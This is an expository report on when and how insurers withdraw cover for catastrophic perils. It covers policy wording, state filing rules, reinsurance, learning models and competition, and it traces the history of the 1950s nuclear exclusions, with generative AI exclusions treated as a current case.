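# Anticipatory and loss-driven withdrawal of insurance cover: nuclear, terrorism, disease, cyber and AI

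## How insurers grant and withdraw cover for a new peril

An insurance policy covers losses from certain causes, called perils, such as fire, theft or a customer's fall on a wet floor. An insurer can remove a specific peril or type of loss from cover by adding a clause called an exclusion. Unlike most exclusions, those for catastrophic perils matter outside the insurance industry, because they leave the loss with the victims, the business that caused it, or the state.

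Insurers have excluded some perils before a major loss and others only after one. US insurers took nuclear hazard out of ordinary policies before any major reactor accident had cost them money. They left terrorism in most commercial policies until the attacks of September 11, 2001, then excluded it within months. Since January 2026, they have had standard wordings they can use to exclude generative AI from business liability policies. Judging whether most will exclude it before a disaster or wait for one requires knowing how insurers come to cover a new peril and how long withdrawing that cover can take.

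### Cover by silence

Suppose a company that makes electric heaters has a property policy on its factory and a commercial general liability policy, the standard US business policy for injury, property damage and related claims by third parties. It then installs an AI system that inspects finished heaters and controls the ovens on the production line, but neither policy mentions AI.

If the system passes a faulty batch of heaters and they set fire to customers' homes, the liability policy pays, because the company is liable for property damage and no exclusion applies. If the system overheats an oven and the factory burns down, the property policy pays, because it covers fire regardless of the cause. The insurer charged no premium for either risk and may not have known the system existed.

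Cover is silent when a policy neither names nor excludes a peril. AI losses have so far mostly fallen under silent cover. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes insurers absorbing them under general liability, professional liability and cyber policies, since nothing in those policies ruled them out. The law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) adds that a cyber or property policy may pay for business lost when a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain. Silence favors the policyholder, but it also leaves the two sides to argue after a loss about whether the policy covers it.

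Market authorities sometimes require insurers either to exclude a peril or to grant affirmative cover, which is cover that a policy expressly provides for a named peril. In July 2019 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace of many separate insurers, imposed this requirement on every policy for cyber losses. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, Lloyd's began with damage to policyholders' own property and extended the requirement to liability and reinsurance in later phases.

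More often, a few specialist insurers write affirmative cover first, because ordinary insurers dislike a risk with no loss history. The ordinary insurers follow once there are claims to study. *Flood Insurance and the Surplus Lines Market* (2019), published by the specialists' trade association, WSIA, gives the example of medical malpractice, where ordinary insurers could not price the risk at first but now write most of the cover.

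### From a draft to the heater company's policy

In the United States, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, usually drafts the wording. Dozens of state and regional bureaus merged to form ISO in 1971. Many insurers use its forms unaltered, usually with some additions of their own, and even insurers that do not subscribe often copy the language closely, according to Insurance Journal's *How Do You Know If It’s an ISO Policy Form?* (2024). One ISO draft can therefore appear in a very large number of policies.

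New wording can also end up in no policies. ISO shows its drafts to advisory panels of insurers, and Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes a library of draft forms that includes some ISO does not plan to file. ISO produces new wording routinely, and the same review counts about 2,000 filings and more than 780 new or revised forms in a single year.

Next comes the regulator. Each US state supervises the policy forms that ordinary ("admitted") insurers sell there, and the rules vary a great deal, as NAIC's *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), a chart from the association of state insurance commissioners, makes plain:

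| Method | What the insurer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | File, then wait for approval or for a set period to pass without refusal | Georgia: 90 days, which the commissioner may extend by another 90 |
| File and use | File before using the form; the state can still disapprove it later | Colorado: certify compliance 31 days before use |
| Use and file | Start using the form, then file it | Indiana, commercial policies: file within 30 days after use begins |

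South Dakota exempts commercial policies from filing, and several states, including Virginia and Pennsylvania, relax the filing rules for large commercial buyers. Large companies may therefore face a new exclusion before small businesses do.

Because ISO wants one form in use nationwide, it files in many states at once, well before the form takes effect. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) described the generative AI exclusions in early October 2025, ahead of a proposed start on January 1, 2026. ISO can move faster under pressure. According to the insurance reference publisher IRMI, ISO filed its first terrorism exclusion in mid-November 2001 for use on January 1, 2002, although it would normally have allowed several months.

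Approval only makes the form available. The exclusion is usually an endorsement, a document attached to a policy that changes its terms, and the insurer must still decide to attach it. NAIC's *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024) notes that when ISO files on insurers' behalf, an insurer may use the material later, use it with changes, or not use it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, the association of independent insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". Some insurers file early just to start the regulator's review period, while others plan to attach the form only to their riskiest customers' policies.

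This makes filing counts unreliable evidence of how much cover has been withdrawn. The same article cites an analysis of over 40,000 forms that insurers filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026, about 15,000 of which were exclusions of some kind. That figure shows what insurers have obtained or sought permission to do, not how many customers have lost cover, and even the people closest to the process may not know that. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the AI exclusions, could not say how many insurers were adopting them when interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In the same article, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said insurers have a commercial reason to hold back, because a policy with a sweeping exclusion is harder to sell.

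If the heater company's insurer does decide to attach it, the change must wait for renewal, because an insurer cannot normally cut cover on its own during the policy's one-year term. The insurer should then tell the customer, since courts in many states will hold it to the old terms if it reduces cover at renewal without notice. Verisk's *ISO's Policy Forms* (2019) advertises ISO's model notices for this purpose. Customers sometimes overlook notices, however, and some cuts are harder to recognize. The law firm Fenwick warns that cover for AI may shrink through revised base forms and narrower definitions, with no conspicuous AI exclusion anywhere in the policy.

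Renewal dates limit how quickly insurers can change their cover. An insurer that decides on January 1 to exclude a peril from all its annual policies will need the whole year to do so. If its renewals are spread evenly over the year, about half of its policies will still lack the exclusion at the end of June.

### Pressure from reinsurers

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. Under a reinsurance treaty, a contract that the parties usually renew each year, a reinsurer takes a share of an insurer's losses on a whole class of policies. Reinsurers don't deal with the heater company, but they can change its cover faster than anyone else in the chain.

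If a reinsurance treaty covers 80% of each liability loss, a $10 million claim costs the insurer $2 million. If the reinsurer then excludes AI from the treaty but the insurer's own policies do not mention it, an AI claim of the same size costs the insurer the full $10 million, for the same premium from the customer. The insurer can raise its price, keep a risk five times as large, or pass the exclusion on to its customers. Late in 2001, many insurers chose to pass on terrorism exclusions. Reinsurers had announced these exclusions well before the treaty renewals of January 1, 2002, and most treaties renewed that month did exclude terrorism, according to IRMI.

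Reinsurance renewals are concentrated on January 1, with another large round on July 1. A reinsurer can therefore change its terms for hundreds of insurers almost overnight, while those insurers' own policies renew one by one. The effect of this mismatch on an insurer depends on its treaty. Some treaties cover each policy until it expires, so a heater policy sold in December keeps its old reinsurance until the following December. Other treaties cover only losses that happen during the treaty year. If one of these renews on January 1 with a new exclusion, the insurer must bear any excluded losses on the December policy itself for the remaining eleven months.

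For AI, the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *Silent AI exposures will require reinsurance to consider* predicts that insurers will check whether their reinsurance treaties match the AI cover they sell, and that reinsurers may attach conditions or exclusions. A sudden change in AI cover would most likely start with reinsurance.

### Why London and the surplus lines market move faster

At Lloyd's, a new clause can circulate without anything like the fifty-state filing round. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) publishes model clauses for insurers there but leaves their use to the parties. The clauses are "purely illustrative", in the standard words of LMA (2026), and an underwriter may adopt, rewrite or ignore them. They can be specific and topical. In 2026, for example, the LMA produced a clause on fees that ships might pay to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

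In the United States, surplus lines insurers cover risks that admitted insurers will not take. They can respond quickly because they have "freedom of rate and form", meaning that they generally need no approval for prices or wording. States supervise their solvency, but state guaranty funds do not pay if a surplus lines insurer fails. One executive told Insurance Journal (2002) about a rush of applications in late June for cover starting on July 1, which surplus lines insurers had to answer at once, with no time to file anything.

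Surplus lines premiums came to $99 billion in 2022, or 11% of US property and casualty premiums, and Lloyd's insurers wrote $15.6 billion of that, according to NAIC (2023). So a clause written in London can apply to an American factory without being filed with a state regulator. With AI, too, some surplus lines insurers were using exclusions before ISO's forms took effect, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

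A London market committee can quickly publish a clause online, and no insurer has to use it. Its publication is therefore an early sign of concern, but rather weak evidence that insurers have withdrawn cover.

### Why old policies stay exposed

An exclusion applies only from the day an insurer adds it to a policy. How much it reduces the insurer's exposure depends on what triggers the policy, and the standard US liability policy comes in two versions with different triggers.

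The occurrence version covers injury or damage that happens during the policy year, no matter when the claim is made. The claims-made version covers claims made during the policy year, usually with a limit on how long ago the injury may have happened. ISO's main generative AI exclusion can be used with both.

Suppose an AI inspection misses a fault in a heater, and the heater burns down a house in November 2026. The heater company's insurer adds an AI exclusion on January 1, 2027, and the homeowner sues in 2029. If the company has occurrence policies, the 2026 policy applies. That policy doesn't mention AI, so the insurer pays, at least two years after it thought it had stopped covering AI losses. If the company has claims-made policies, the 2029 policy applies and the exclusion defeats the claim, though the company may still be covered if it reported the fire to its insurer in 2026 or bought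 extra time for reporting claims. If the house had burned in February 2027, both types of policy would have excluded the loss, even if the heater had left the factory in 2025, because occurrence cover depends on the date of the damage rather than the date of the inspection.

Insurers with claims-made policies can end their exposure to a peril within about a year of deciding to, while those with occurrence policies can only stop taking on more. If the harm takes a long time to surface, occurrence insurers may keep paying under silent policies long after every current policy excludes it.

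### Three dates and two patterns

Three dates make the cases comparable. The loss date is when the first market-moving insured loss occurred. The wording date is when a standard exclusion was published. The adoption date is when most affected policies or reinsurance treaties contained the exclusion.

Withdrawal is anticipatory if insurers adopt the exclusion before any loss occurs, and loss-driven if they adopt it after a major insured loss and because of it. The causal link needs separate evidence, such as reinsurers announcing new terms in response to the event, since an exclusion might spread after a disaster for unrelated reasons.

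Small losses do not set a loss date, because they can worry an underwriter without changing the market. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, cited by Regulation Tomorrow, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. A wording date does not require a loss either. Lam said in National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* that Verisk had no specific scenario in mind when it wrote the AI exclusion and wanted to give insurers options for a new technology.

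The wording date is the easiest of the three to find and the easiest to misread. Here is an invented history of cover for delivery drones:

| Date | Event | Share of policies with the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | A drafting body publishes a standard drone exclusion | 0% |
| October, year 1 | Most states have approved it | 0% |
| January, year 2 | A few insurers attach it to their riskiest accounts | 6% |
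| June, year 2 | A bad software update brings down thousands of drones; insurers pay $5 billion | 8% |
| January, year 3 | Reinsurers exclude drones from most treaties | 20% |
| August, year 3 | Insurers have attached it at most renewals | 55% |

The exclusion wording appeared fifteen months before the loss, and a newspaper in year 1 could have reported that insurers were abandoning drones. But 92% of policies were still silent on drones when the loss occurred, and insurers paid. The withdrawal was loss-driven because the adoption date, January of year 3 for treaties and August of that year for policies, came after the loss. If the accident had not happened and the other rows were unchanged, the same exclusion would be anticipatory. If the table ended after January of year 2, it would show no withdrawal yet, only a form that most insurers had not used.

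## Why insurers act before a loss, after one, or not at all

The drone insurers in the invented history left a standard exclusion off most of their policies, and they may have had sound reasons. An insurer deciding whether to exclude a peril must consider how much of its capital one event could destroy, how well anyone knows the odds, and what its competitors will do. A disaster changes all three at once, which is why so many exclusions are introduced after a disaster.

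### Berliner's criteria

Most discussions of whether insurers can cover a peril start from nine criteria that the insurance theorist Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Five are actuarial. Losses should be random and independent of one another, the largest possible loss should be within the insurer's means, the average loss should be moderate, and losses should be frequent enough to provide data. The fifth is that customers should not know far more about the risk than the insurer does, or grow careless once they have cover. Two criteria concern the market, where both sides must accept the premium and the limit on what the policy pays. The last two require that public policy and the law allow the cover.

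The criteria are still in use. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), for example, applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*. The criteria overlap, as *AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* points out. If a peril rarely causes losses, its average loss is usually hard to estimate.

Berliner's criteria do little to explain when insurers withdraw cover. Terrorism in the United States met the criteria no better in August 2001 than in October, yet insurers covered it in August and were trying to exclude it in October. A peril can fail the same tests for decades before anyone excludes it. The timing depends on whether insurers have noticed the failure and whether they can afford to act on it.

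### Accumulation against capital

A hypothetical insurer has $300 million of capital and has sold 1,000 policies of $1 million each. Every policy has a 0.5% chance of a total loss each year. Claims average $5 million a year, but the danger to the insurer depends on whether the losses are independent or share a cause.

| | Independent losses | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $5m | $5m |
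| Standard deviation | About $2.2m | About $70m |
| A very bad year | 15 losses, or $15m | 1,000 losses, or $1bn |
| Yearly chance that claims exceed capital | Practically zero | 0.5% |

If losses were independent, the insurer would see more than 15 claims in a year less than once in 10,000 years, because of the law of large numbers. *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage* (Kunreuther, 1998) explains that the variance of the average claim falls in proportion to the number of policies, so an insurer becomes safer by selling more of them. When losses share a common cause, selling more policies makes the insurer less safe, because each one adds another $1 million to the loss from the same disaster.

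Many insurers handle this danger with a rule that economists call safety-first. John Stone described it in a 1973 analysis of underwriting, which *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) summarizes. The insurer chooses the highest probability of insolvency it will tolerate and turns down any business that would push it past that limit. Within that limit, it tries to maximize profit.

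Suppose the insurer in the example tolerates a 0.1% chance of insolvency. The independent policies easily meet that limit, but the common-cause policies don't. Raising the price won't solve this, because the insurer would need another $700 million to survive the event, or $700,000 in premium for each $1 million policy. It can instead cut the number of policies to 300, buy $700 million of reinsurance, or exclude the common cause. If it tolerates a 1% chance of insolvency, it can keep all 1,000 policies without buying reinsurance or excluding the common cause.

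The rule works only if someone has calculated the 0.5%, and with silent cover probably nobody has. Before September 11, insurers thought the risk of terrorism so low that they neither identified nor priced it separately from other business cover, according to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002), testimony to Congress from its audit office. Ordinary financial checks might not have alerted them either. Kunreuther and his coauthors note that US regulators look more closely at an insurer whose premiums exceed three times its capital. If the insurer in the example collected $10 million for its 1,000 policies, its ratio would be 0.03, and it would look very safe.

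### Ambiguous odds

The example assumes that everyone agrees on the 0.5%. For a new peril, experts may disagree widely about the probability or have no data from which to estimate it. Economists call such a probability ambiguous, and there is good survey evidence that insurance professionals dislike ambiguity.

For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) surveyed the 1,165 North American members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, and 469 replied. Each actuary priced a one-year warranty for a computer maker on a component that would cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts agreed on the chance of failure. Others received the same figure as a best estimate, but read that experts disagreed and that the figure deserved little confidence. The survey also varied whether machines would fail independently or all together. The table gives the expected loss as a share of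 the price the actuaries asked, so a lower figure means a higher price.

| | Machines fail independently | All machines fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the odds | 85% | 60% |
| Experts disagree | 56% | 36% |

A figure of 36% means that the price is nearly three times the expected loss. Six actuaries refused to insure, and five of them had the version in which experts disagreed and all the machines would fail together. The right-hand column conflicts with standard economic theory, which holds that if either every machine fails or none does, an insurer that maximizes expected utility should charge the same whether its 1% is a firm figure or an average of conflicting opinions. In one version, with 100,000 machines and a 1% chance that all would fail, the median price per machine rose from about $1.20 to about $11 when the odds became ambiguous. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered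 each version of this kind, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

Underwriters, who decide whether to accept a risk, gave milder answers. In a survey that drew replies from 43 insurance companies, Kunreuther and colleagues asked underwriters to price a 1% chance that an underground storage tank would leak and cause $1 million of damage, an expected loss of $10,000. Their answers implied a premium of about $17,500 when both the probability and the size of the loss were clear, and $32,300 when neither was.

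These are all cases of charging more, whereas an exclusion is a refusal to sell at any price. The same researchers also interviewed reinsurance underwriters, because only 9% had answered their questionnaire. The underwriters said they would probably still cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, but might charge more for it. They tended to decline outright if they suspected that an important fact was missing or could not tell how good their information was. This suggests that a peril with a wide but known range of estimates may only become more expensive, while one that insurers do not think they understand may be excluded.

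A later theory by Dietz and Walker (2017) combines ambiguity with safety-first. Their insurer maximizes profit but must keep its chance of ruin acceptable given the whole range of estimates. If the insurer in the example tolerates a 1% chance of ruin, and its experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 2%, a cautious manager might exclude the peril before any loss occurs, even though the best estimate is still 0.5%.

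The aversion to ambiguity found in these surveys does not mean that insurers will exclude every ambiguous peril early. Respondents were given a description of the peril and had no competitor offering to take the customer. An underwriter renewing a factory policy that is silent on AI may never consider how likely an AI failure is, in which case an aversion to ambiguity would not affect the decision.

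### Learning from quiet years and from a shock

Actuaries with little data usually revise their estimates using credibility theory, which Hogarth and Kunreuther describe as equivalent to Bayes's theorem. In their account, the actuary starts with a prior belief, which is more diffuse when there is less past experience, and adjusts it as new experience comes in.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent a belief about a yearly probability. It has two parameters, a and b, and the estimate is a divided by a + b. A year with an event adds one to a, and a year without one adds one to b. Beta(1,199) gives an estimate of 0.5%, with the same weight as a record of one event in 200 years. Beta(10,1990) also gives 0.5%, but with the weight of 2,000 years of records instead of 200.

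| | Vague belief, Beta(1,199) | Firm belief, Beta(10,1990) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| After nine quiet years | 0.48% | 0.50% |
| After an event in the tenth year | 0.95% | 0.55% |

Nine years without a loss barely change the insurer's estimate, even if its starting belief is vague. One event then doubles the estimate. The jump is larger when the starting belief is lower and vaguer. An insurer that began with Beta(0.1,199.9), an estimate of 0.05%, would raise it about elevenfold after a single event. If insurers learned only from their own claims, they would almost never exclude a rare peril in advance, because their records would show no losses from it before the first disaster. They need other evidence of danger, such as an engineering study or an accident that nobody had insured.

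Before September 11, insurers seem to have estimated the risk of terrorism as very low. *Catastrophic Events, Parameter Uncertainty and the Breakdown of Implicit Long-Term Contracting* (Cummins and Lewis, 2002) reports that they had put the probability of attacks on private US companies at home at "effectively zero" and had treated the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the Oklahoma City bombing as aberrations. To see what the 2001 attacks changed, Cummins and Lewis tracked the share prices of 43 US insurers, after removing movements explained by the wider market. The volatility of the remaining movements nearly doubled in the week after the attacks and was just as high when measured over 20 days. The wider market's volatility also jumped, but over the same 20 days it was back to normal.

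They ran the same test on two natural disasters. Volatility rose and stayed high after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, but hardly moved after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, even though it was one of the costliest insured disasters until then. They attribute this to Andrew, which had already led insurers to raise their estimates for natural disasters of all kinds. That fits the Beta model, in which a second event changes a belief less than the first. However, share prices reflect what investors feared, and underwriters may have drawn different conclusions.

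A shock can also reveal an accumulation that insurers had missed, and this may matter more than the new estimate of the odds. Suppose the insurer in the example believes its 1,000 policies are independent, and so thinks its chance of ruin is practically zero. If a disaster elsewhere shows that such policies share a cause of loss, its estimate rises to 0.5%, even though the average claims bill is still $5 million. Cummins and Lewis think that insurers of large high-rise offices probably revised their estimates in this way after September 11.

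### Lost capital

A disaster can reduce insurers' capital as well as change their beliefs. Suppose the insurer in the example had kept to safety-first and sold only 150 common-cause policies. The event costs it $150 million and leaves it with $150 million. The maximum number of such policies it can carry without risking insolvency falls from 300 to 150, so it has to be more selective even if its view of the odds hasn't changed.

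An insurer that has lost capital could in principle sell shares and carry on. But managers know more than investors about how large the losses will be, so investors are wary and new capital is expensive. Gron and Lucas, in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, found that the money insurers raised by issuing securities or cutting payouts to shareholders was small compared with the capital they had lost. Insurers mostly waited for future profits to replace it.

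This effect is hard to distinguish from learning, since both make cover more expensive and scarcer after a loss. Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, separated the two by comparing different types of catastrophe. A hurricane should not change insurers' view of earthquake risk in California, so if earthquake reinsurance also becomes more expensive after a hurricane, the likely reason is that the same capital supports both. Using contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter arranged between 1970 and 1994, they estimated that a $10 billion catastrophe raised average reinsurance prices by 19% to 40% and cut the amount that insurers bought by 5% to 16%. Lost capital explained most of this, and they found only limited evidence of learning. Gron (1994), in *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets*, reported support for the same mechanism in industry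 data for 1949–90, which showed that insurers earned wider margins when capital was scarce.

Learning probably still matters for a new peril. Hurricanes and earthquakes have long records, so insurers' beliefs about them should be closer to the firm column in the table, where one event changes little. Froot and O'Connell's data include no event like the first terrorist attack on a scale insurers had thought impossible.

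Lost capital also doesn't explain why insurers exclude one peril instead of charging more for everything. After Andrew, reinsurers raised their prices steeply, but prices fell again within a few years. After September 11, they stopped covering terrorism in most contracts. Cummins and Lewis take this as a hint that terrorism was a different kind of shock, since scientists can model wind and ground movement but not an attacker's plans. Ambiguity would then determine which peril insurers drop when they are short of capital. This is consistent with research that Kunreuther and his coauthors review, which finds that insurers with several lines of business tend to cut back where they are least certain of the losses.

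After a major unexpected loss, an insurer that has lost half its capital and doubled its estimate of the odds of another has two good reasons to stop offering cover. The Insurer's *Black swans in plain sight* is therefore a little unfair to call exclusion the "knee-jerk reaction" to such a loss.

### Why staying silent can pay

Now suppose the insurer has competitors, whose policies are all silent on the risk. It has calculated that one event could cost it $1 billion and is considering an exclusion.

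Shareholders can lose no more than the capital they have put in. If the event happens, they lose $300 million, and the other $700 million goes unpaid or falls on a state guaranty fund. Their expected yearly loss from staying silent is 0.5% of $300 million, or $1.5 million. Others bear the remaining $3.5 million of the $5 million average yearly loss. If being the only insurer to exclude the risk would drive away customers worth $6 million a year in profit, the shareholders do better by staying silent.

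They still do better by keeping the cover after a shock has raised the estimate to 0.95%, because their expected loss is then about $2.9 million. The probability would have to reach 2% before it was worthwhile for an insurer to exclude the risk on its own. On these figures, learning by itself does not cause a withdrawal, early or late. Withdrawal requires a change in the second-to-last column of the next table.

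| Situation | Yearly chance | Expected loss to shareholders from silence | Profit lost by excluding | Better for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event yet, rivals silent | 0.50% | $1.5m | $6m | Silence |
| After an event, rivals silent | 0.95% | $2.9m | $6m | Silence |
| No event yet, most rivals exclude | 0.50% | $1.5m | $1m | Exclusion |
| After an event, rivals short of capital | 0.95% | $2.9m | $2m | Exclusion |

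In the third row, no loss has occurred and no one's estimate of the odds has changed. The insurer excludes the risk because its customers can no longer easily find silent cover elsewhere. Every insurer could prefer the third row to the first and still remain in the first, because none wants to exclude the risk alone. The fourth row shows another way a disaster can lead to exclusions. An insurer can exclude the risk because rivals that have lost capital are unable to take on the customers who leave.

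The idea that insurers compete in this way has plenty of support. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes documented cases of insurers failing to coordinate and underpricing risks to gain market share. Feldblum's *Underwriting Cycles and Business Strategies* argues that accounts of swings in insurance prices have underestimated competitive pressure. Ambiguity may aggravate the problem through what economists call the winner's curse. When insurers hold different estimates of a risk, the one with the lowest estimate offers the lowest price and wins the business, quite possibly because its estimate is wrong. With silent cover, the insurer that worries least about a peril has an advantage over one that has studied it.

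Shared wordings, reinsurers and regulators can each change the calculation, though not to the same degree. With a standard ISO exclusion, an insurer doesn't have to draft its own and knows its rivals can use the same wording, but it may still face most of the $6 million penalty if they don't. This is one reason an exclusion can be available long before insurers adopt it.

A reinsurer has more influence. If a treaty pays 80% of the insurer's losses, the $1 billion event costs the insurer $200 million and it survives. Once the treaty excludes the peril, the same event ruins it. The expected loss to shareholders rises only from $1 million to $1.5 million, still far below $6 million, but the chance of insolvency rises from zero to 0.5%, which a safety-first manager cannot ignore. If reinsurers change many treaties on the same January 1, the insurer's rivals face the same problem, and its customers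 have fewer other insurers to turn to.

Regulators can act on the whole market by requiring insurers to hold capital against accumulated exposure, or by requiring every policy to state whether it covers the risk, as Lloyd's did for cyber losses. They can also make exclusion easier. According to GAO, most states approved ISO's terrorism exclusion in early 2002 partly because they feared for insurers that had lost their reinsurance. If a regulator forbids an exclusion, insurers have to charge more, leave the market, or carry the risk.

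### What the example leaves out

The most serious omission is franchise value, meaning the future profits that an insurer forfeits if it fails. Shareholders lose those along with the capital. If the franchise is worth $900 million, the event costs them $1.2 billion, and a 0.5% chance of that loss equals the $6 million they would lose by excluding alone. An insurer with a more valuable franchise should exclude at once. When the shock raises the probability to 0.95%, the break-even franchise value falls to about $330 million. Insurers with franchise values between $330 million and $900 million would therefore keep selling silent cover before the shock and exclude after it, even if their rivals did nothing. Learning can thus lead a well-established insurer to exclude, while an insurer with little franchise value may go on selling silent cover.

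Managers can lose their careers in an insolvency and, unlike shareholders, cannot spread that risk over many companies. Hogarth and Kunreuther cite this as a reason insurers behave more cautiously than their owners might want. It supports safety-first and weakens the case for silence, provided the managers know about the accumulation.

Solvency rules can have a large effect or none, depending on how rare a loss they cover. A rule that requires enough capital for a one-in-250-year loss would make the insurer hold the full $1 billion, because the event has a one-in-200 chance of happening each year. A one-in-100-year rule would require no capital for the event, even after its estimated probability had risen to 0.95%.

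The Beta model assumes that the true odds stay the same, but Cutler and Zeckhauser, in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*, stress that catastrophe risk changes over time. If the odds are rising, nine quiet years are even weaker evidence than the table suggests. The example also lets the insurer choose only between silence and total exclusion. A real insurer could lower its limits, raise the deductible (the part of each loss that the customer bears), or exclude the peril and sell back some of the cover as a write-back. The $6 million figure is invented. In practice it would vary with the market, and would be higher in a soft one, when rivals are eager for business.

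### Which perils should go early and which late

Whether an insurer can sensibly exclude a peril on its own depends heavily on how many customers it insures. Suppose two perils each have a 0.5% chance of costing an insurer $1 billion in one event. The first is concentrated in 100 policies of $10 million, each of which earns $10,000 of profit. If the insurer excludes this peril and all 100 customers leave, it gives up $1 million of profit to avoid an expected loss of $1.5 million, so excluding it makes sense even if other insurers still cover it.

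The second peril could cause a $10,000 loss on each of 100,000 policies, each earning $3,000. To remove it, the insurer must add the exclusion to every policy. If only 2% of customers leave over it, the insurer gives up $6 million, and leaving the policies silent on the peril is the better choice. This peril is also harder to notice, because an underwriter looking at any single policy sees only a small possible loss of $10,000. The $1 billion total is visible only when somebody adds up the whole portfolio.

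Anticipatory withdrawal should therefore be most likely where insurers can picture the worst case, few customers need the cover, and a reinsurer or shared arrangement makes insurers act together. Nuclear reactors are an obvious candidate. Coordination matters less when there are very few customers, as the 100-policy case shows, and more as their number grows. When a peril is spread thinly through many ordinary policies, insurers should mostly stay silent about it until a large loss reveals how much exposure has accumulated and depletes the capital of rivals who would have taken their customers.

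Insurers should never need to exclude a peril whose losses are independent, because they can price it, and a run of claims will lead to higher premiums instead of an exclusion. A dangerous peril may also stay in policies for years because the event has not happened and no insurer will exclude it first. A long record without exclusions is compatible with either explanation.

It would be strong evidence against this argument if insurers excluded a thinly spread peril from most of their policies when there had been no major loss and no pressure from reinsurers or regulators. The argument also implies that when insurers do stop covering such a peril, reinsurance treaties should exclude it before most insurance policies do, because a reinsurer covers many insurers' portfolios and can add up exposures that each insurer sees only in part.

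## Nuclear hazard: excluded before any major accident

Until 1954, the US government had a legal monopoly on nuclear reactors, and insurers had little reason to think about them. That year's Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and run reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that also produced the country's nuclear weapons. By mid-1958, US insurers were adding nuclear exclusions to nearly every kind of policy they sold.

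Insurers moved the risk they had excluded into pools, in which more than a hundred insurers each took a small share of every reactor the pool covered. The pools needed the exclusions to raise enough capacity, and reactor companies would have been left uninsured if insurers had excluded the risk without forming pools.

### From the Atomic Energy Act to the exclusions

Soon after the Act passed, companies planning reactors asked for liability cover of $50 million to $100 million. Insurers then considered $10 million "a major operation", according to Butler's 1959 paper for actuaries, *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*. Butler guessed that insurers worldwide would have offered at most $20 million on any one risk.

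In March 1955, the AEC cleared ten insurance executives, known as the Insurance Study Group, to study its records and visit its plants. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the preliminary report they wrote in June. The executives judged a catastrophe unlikely but potentially worse than anything industry had known. They thought they could insure the machinery much as they insured boilers. They worried most about claims from the public, because an accident could injure people and damage property well beyond the plant. They took no position on whether the government should bear part of the risk, but they wanted strict safety standards as a condition of every license.

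That October, the group estimated that insurers could provide $25 million of liability cover for each plant. It invited every American insurer to join a pool. By May 1956, shareholder-owned insurers had formed one pool for liability and one for property, and mutual insurers had formed a third for both. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* reports that the three pools together could offer $60 million of liability cover for a plant and $60 million for damage to it. Mazuzan and Walker write that, until then, insurers had never offered any industry more than $15 million.

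The liability pools took on their first customer in March 1957. That month the AEC published WASH-740, a study of what could happen if a large reactor melted down completely. Its estimates ranged from no casualties to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, and from about $500,000 to $7 billion of property damage. Some experts declined to estimate the chance of a serious accident. Others suggested between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year for each large reactor.

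The pools could not cover anything close to $7 billion. General Electric and the power company Commonwealth Edison had been asking for federal help since 1955. But in January 1956, a panel advising Congress called federal insurance a threat to private nuclear enterprise and wanted it only as a last resort. Still, according to the minutes of an Atomic Energy Commission meeting, a Mr. Mitchell explained that a draft bill assumed companies would need protection beyond private insurance to encourage them to build power reactors.

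Congress acted on that assumption in the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. A reactor operator had to show that it could pay claims up to a set amount, which in practice meant buying a pool policy. The government would then pay up to $500 million more for each accident. The Act removed all liability above the combined total, which was $560 million for a plant with the full $60 million of private cover. That was 8% of the worst property damage estimated in WASH-740.

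Ordinary insurers introduced their exclusions at about the same time. Property insurers began in 1957, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Exclusion Clauses In Property Insurance Forms* (2012). Liability insurers followed on March 1, 1958 for business policies and June 1 for personal ones. Reinsurers started adding the exclusion to all their treaties as soon as the insurers acted, so an insurer that left it out probably had no reinsurance for nuclear risk. If business policies were annual and renewed evenly through the year, most would have had the exclusion by about September 1958.

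The withdrawal was anticipatory, although an accident occurred five months before the liability exclusion. In October 1957, a fire in a government reactor at Windscale in England contaminated nearby pasture, and the authorities poured the farms' milk into the sea. Insurers knew about the fire from the press, according to *From lobbyists to backstage diplomats* (Kyrtsis and Rentetzi, 2021), and it may have strengthened their resolve. But it was not a loss to the American market, and the pools' members already had their own reason to exclude nuclear hazard from policies outside the pools.

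### What ordinary insurers stopped covering and what they kept

The property exclusion removed cover for direct or indirect loss from nuclear reaction, radiation or radioactive contamination. But if a reactor accident started a fire in a nearby house, the homeowner's fire policy still paid for the fire damage, though not for contamination.

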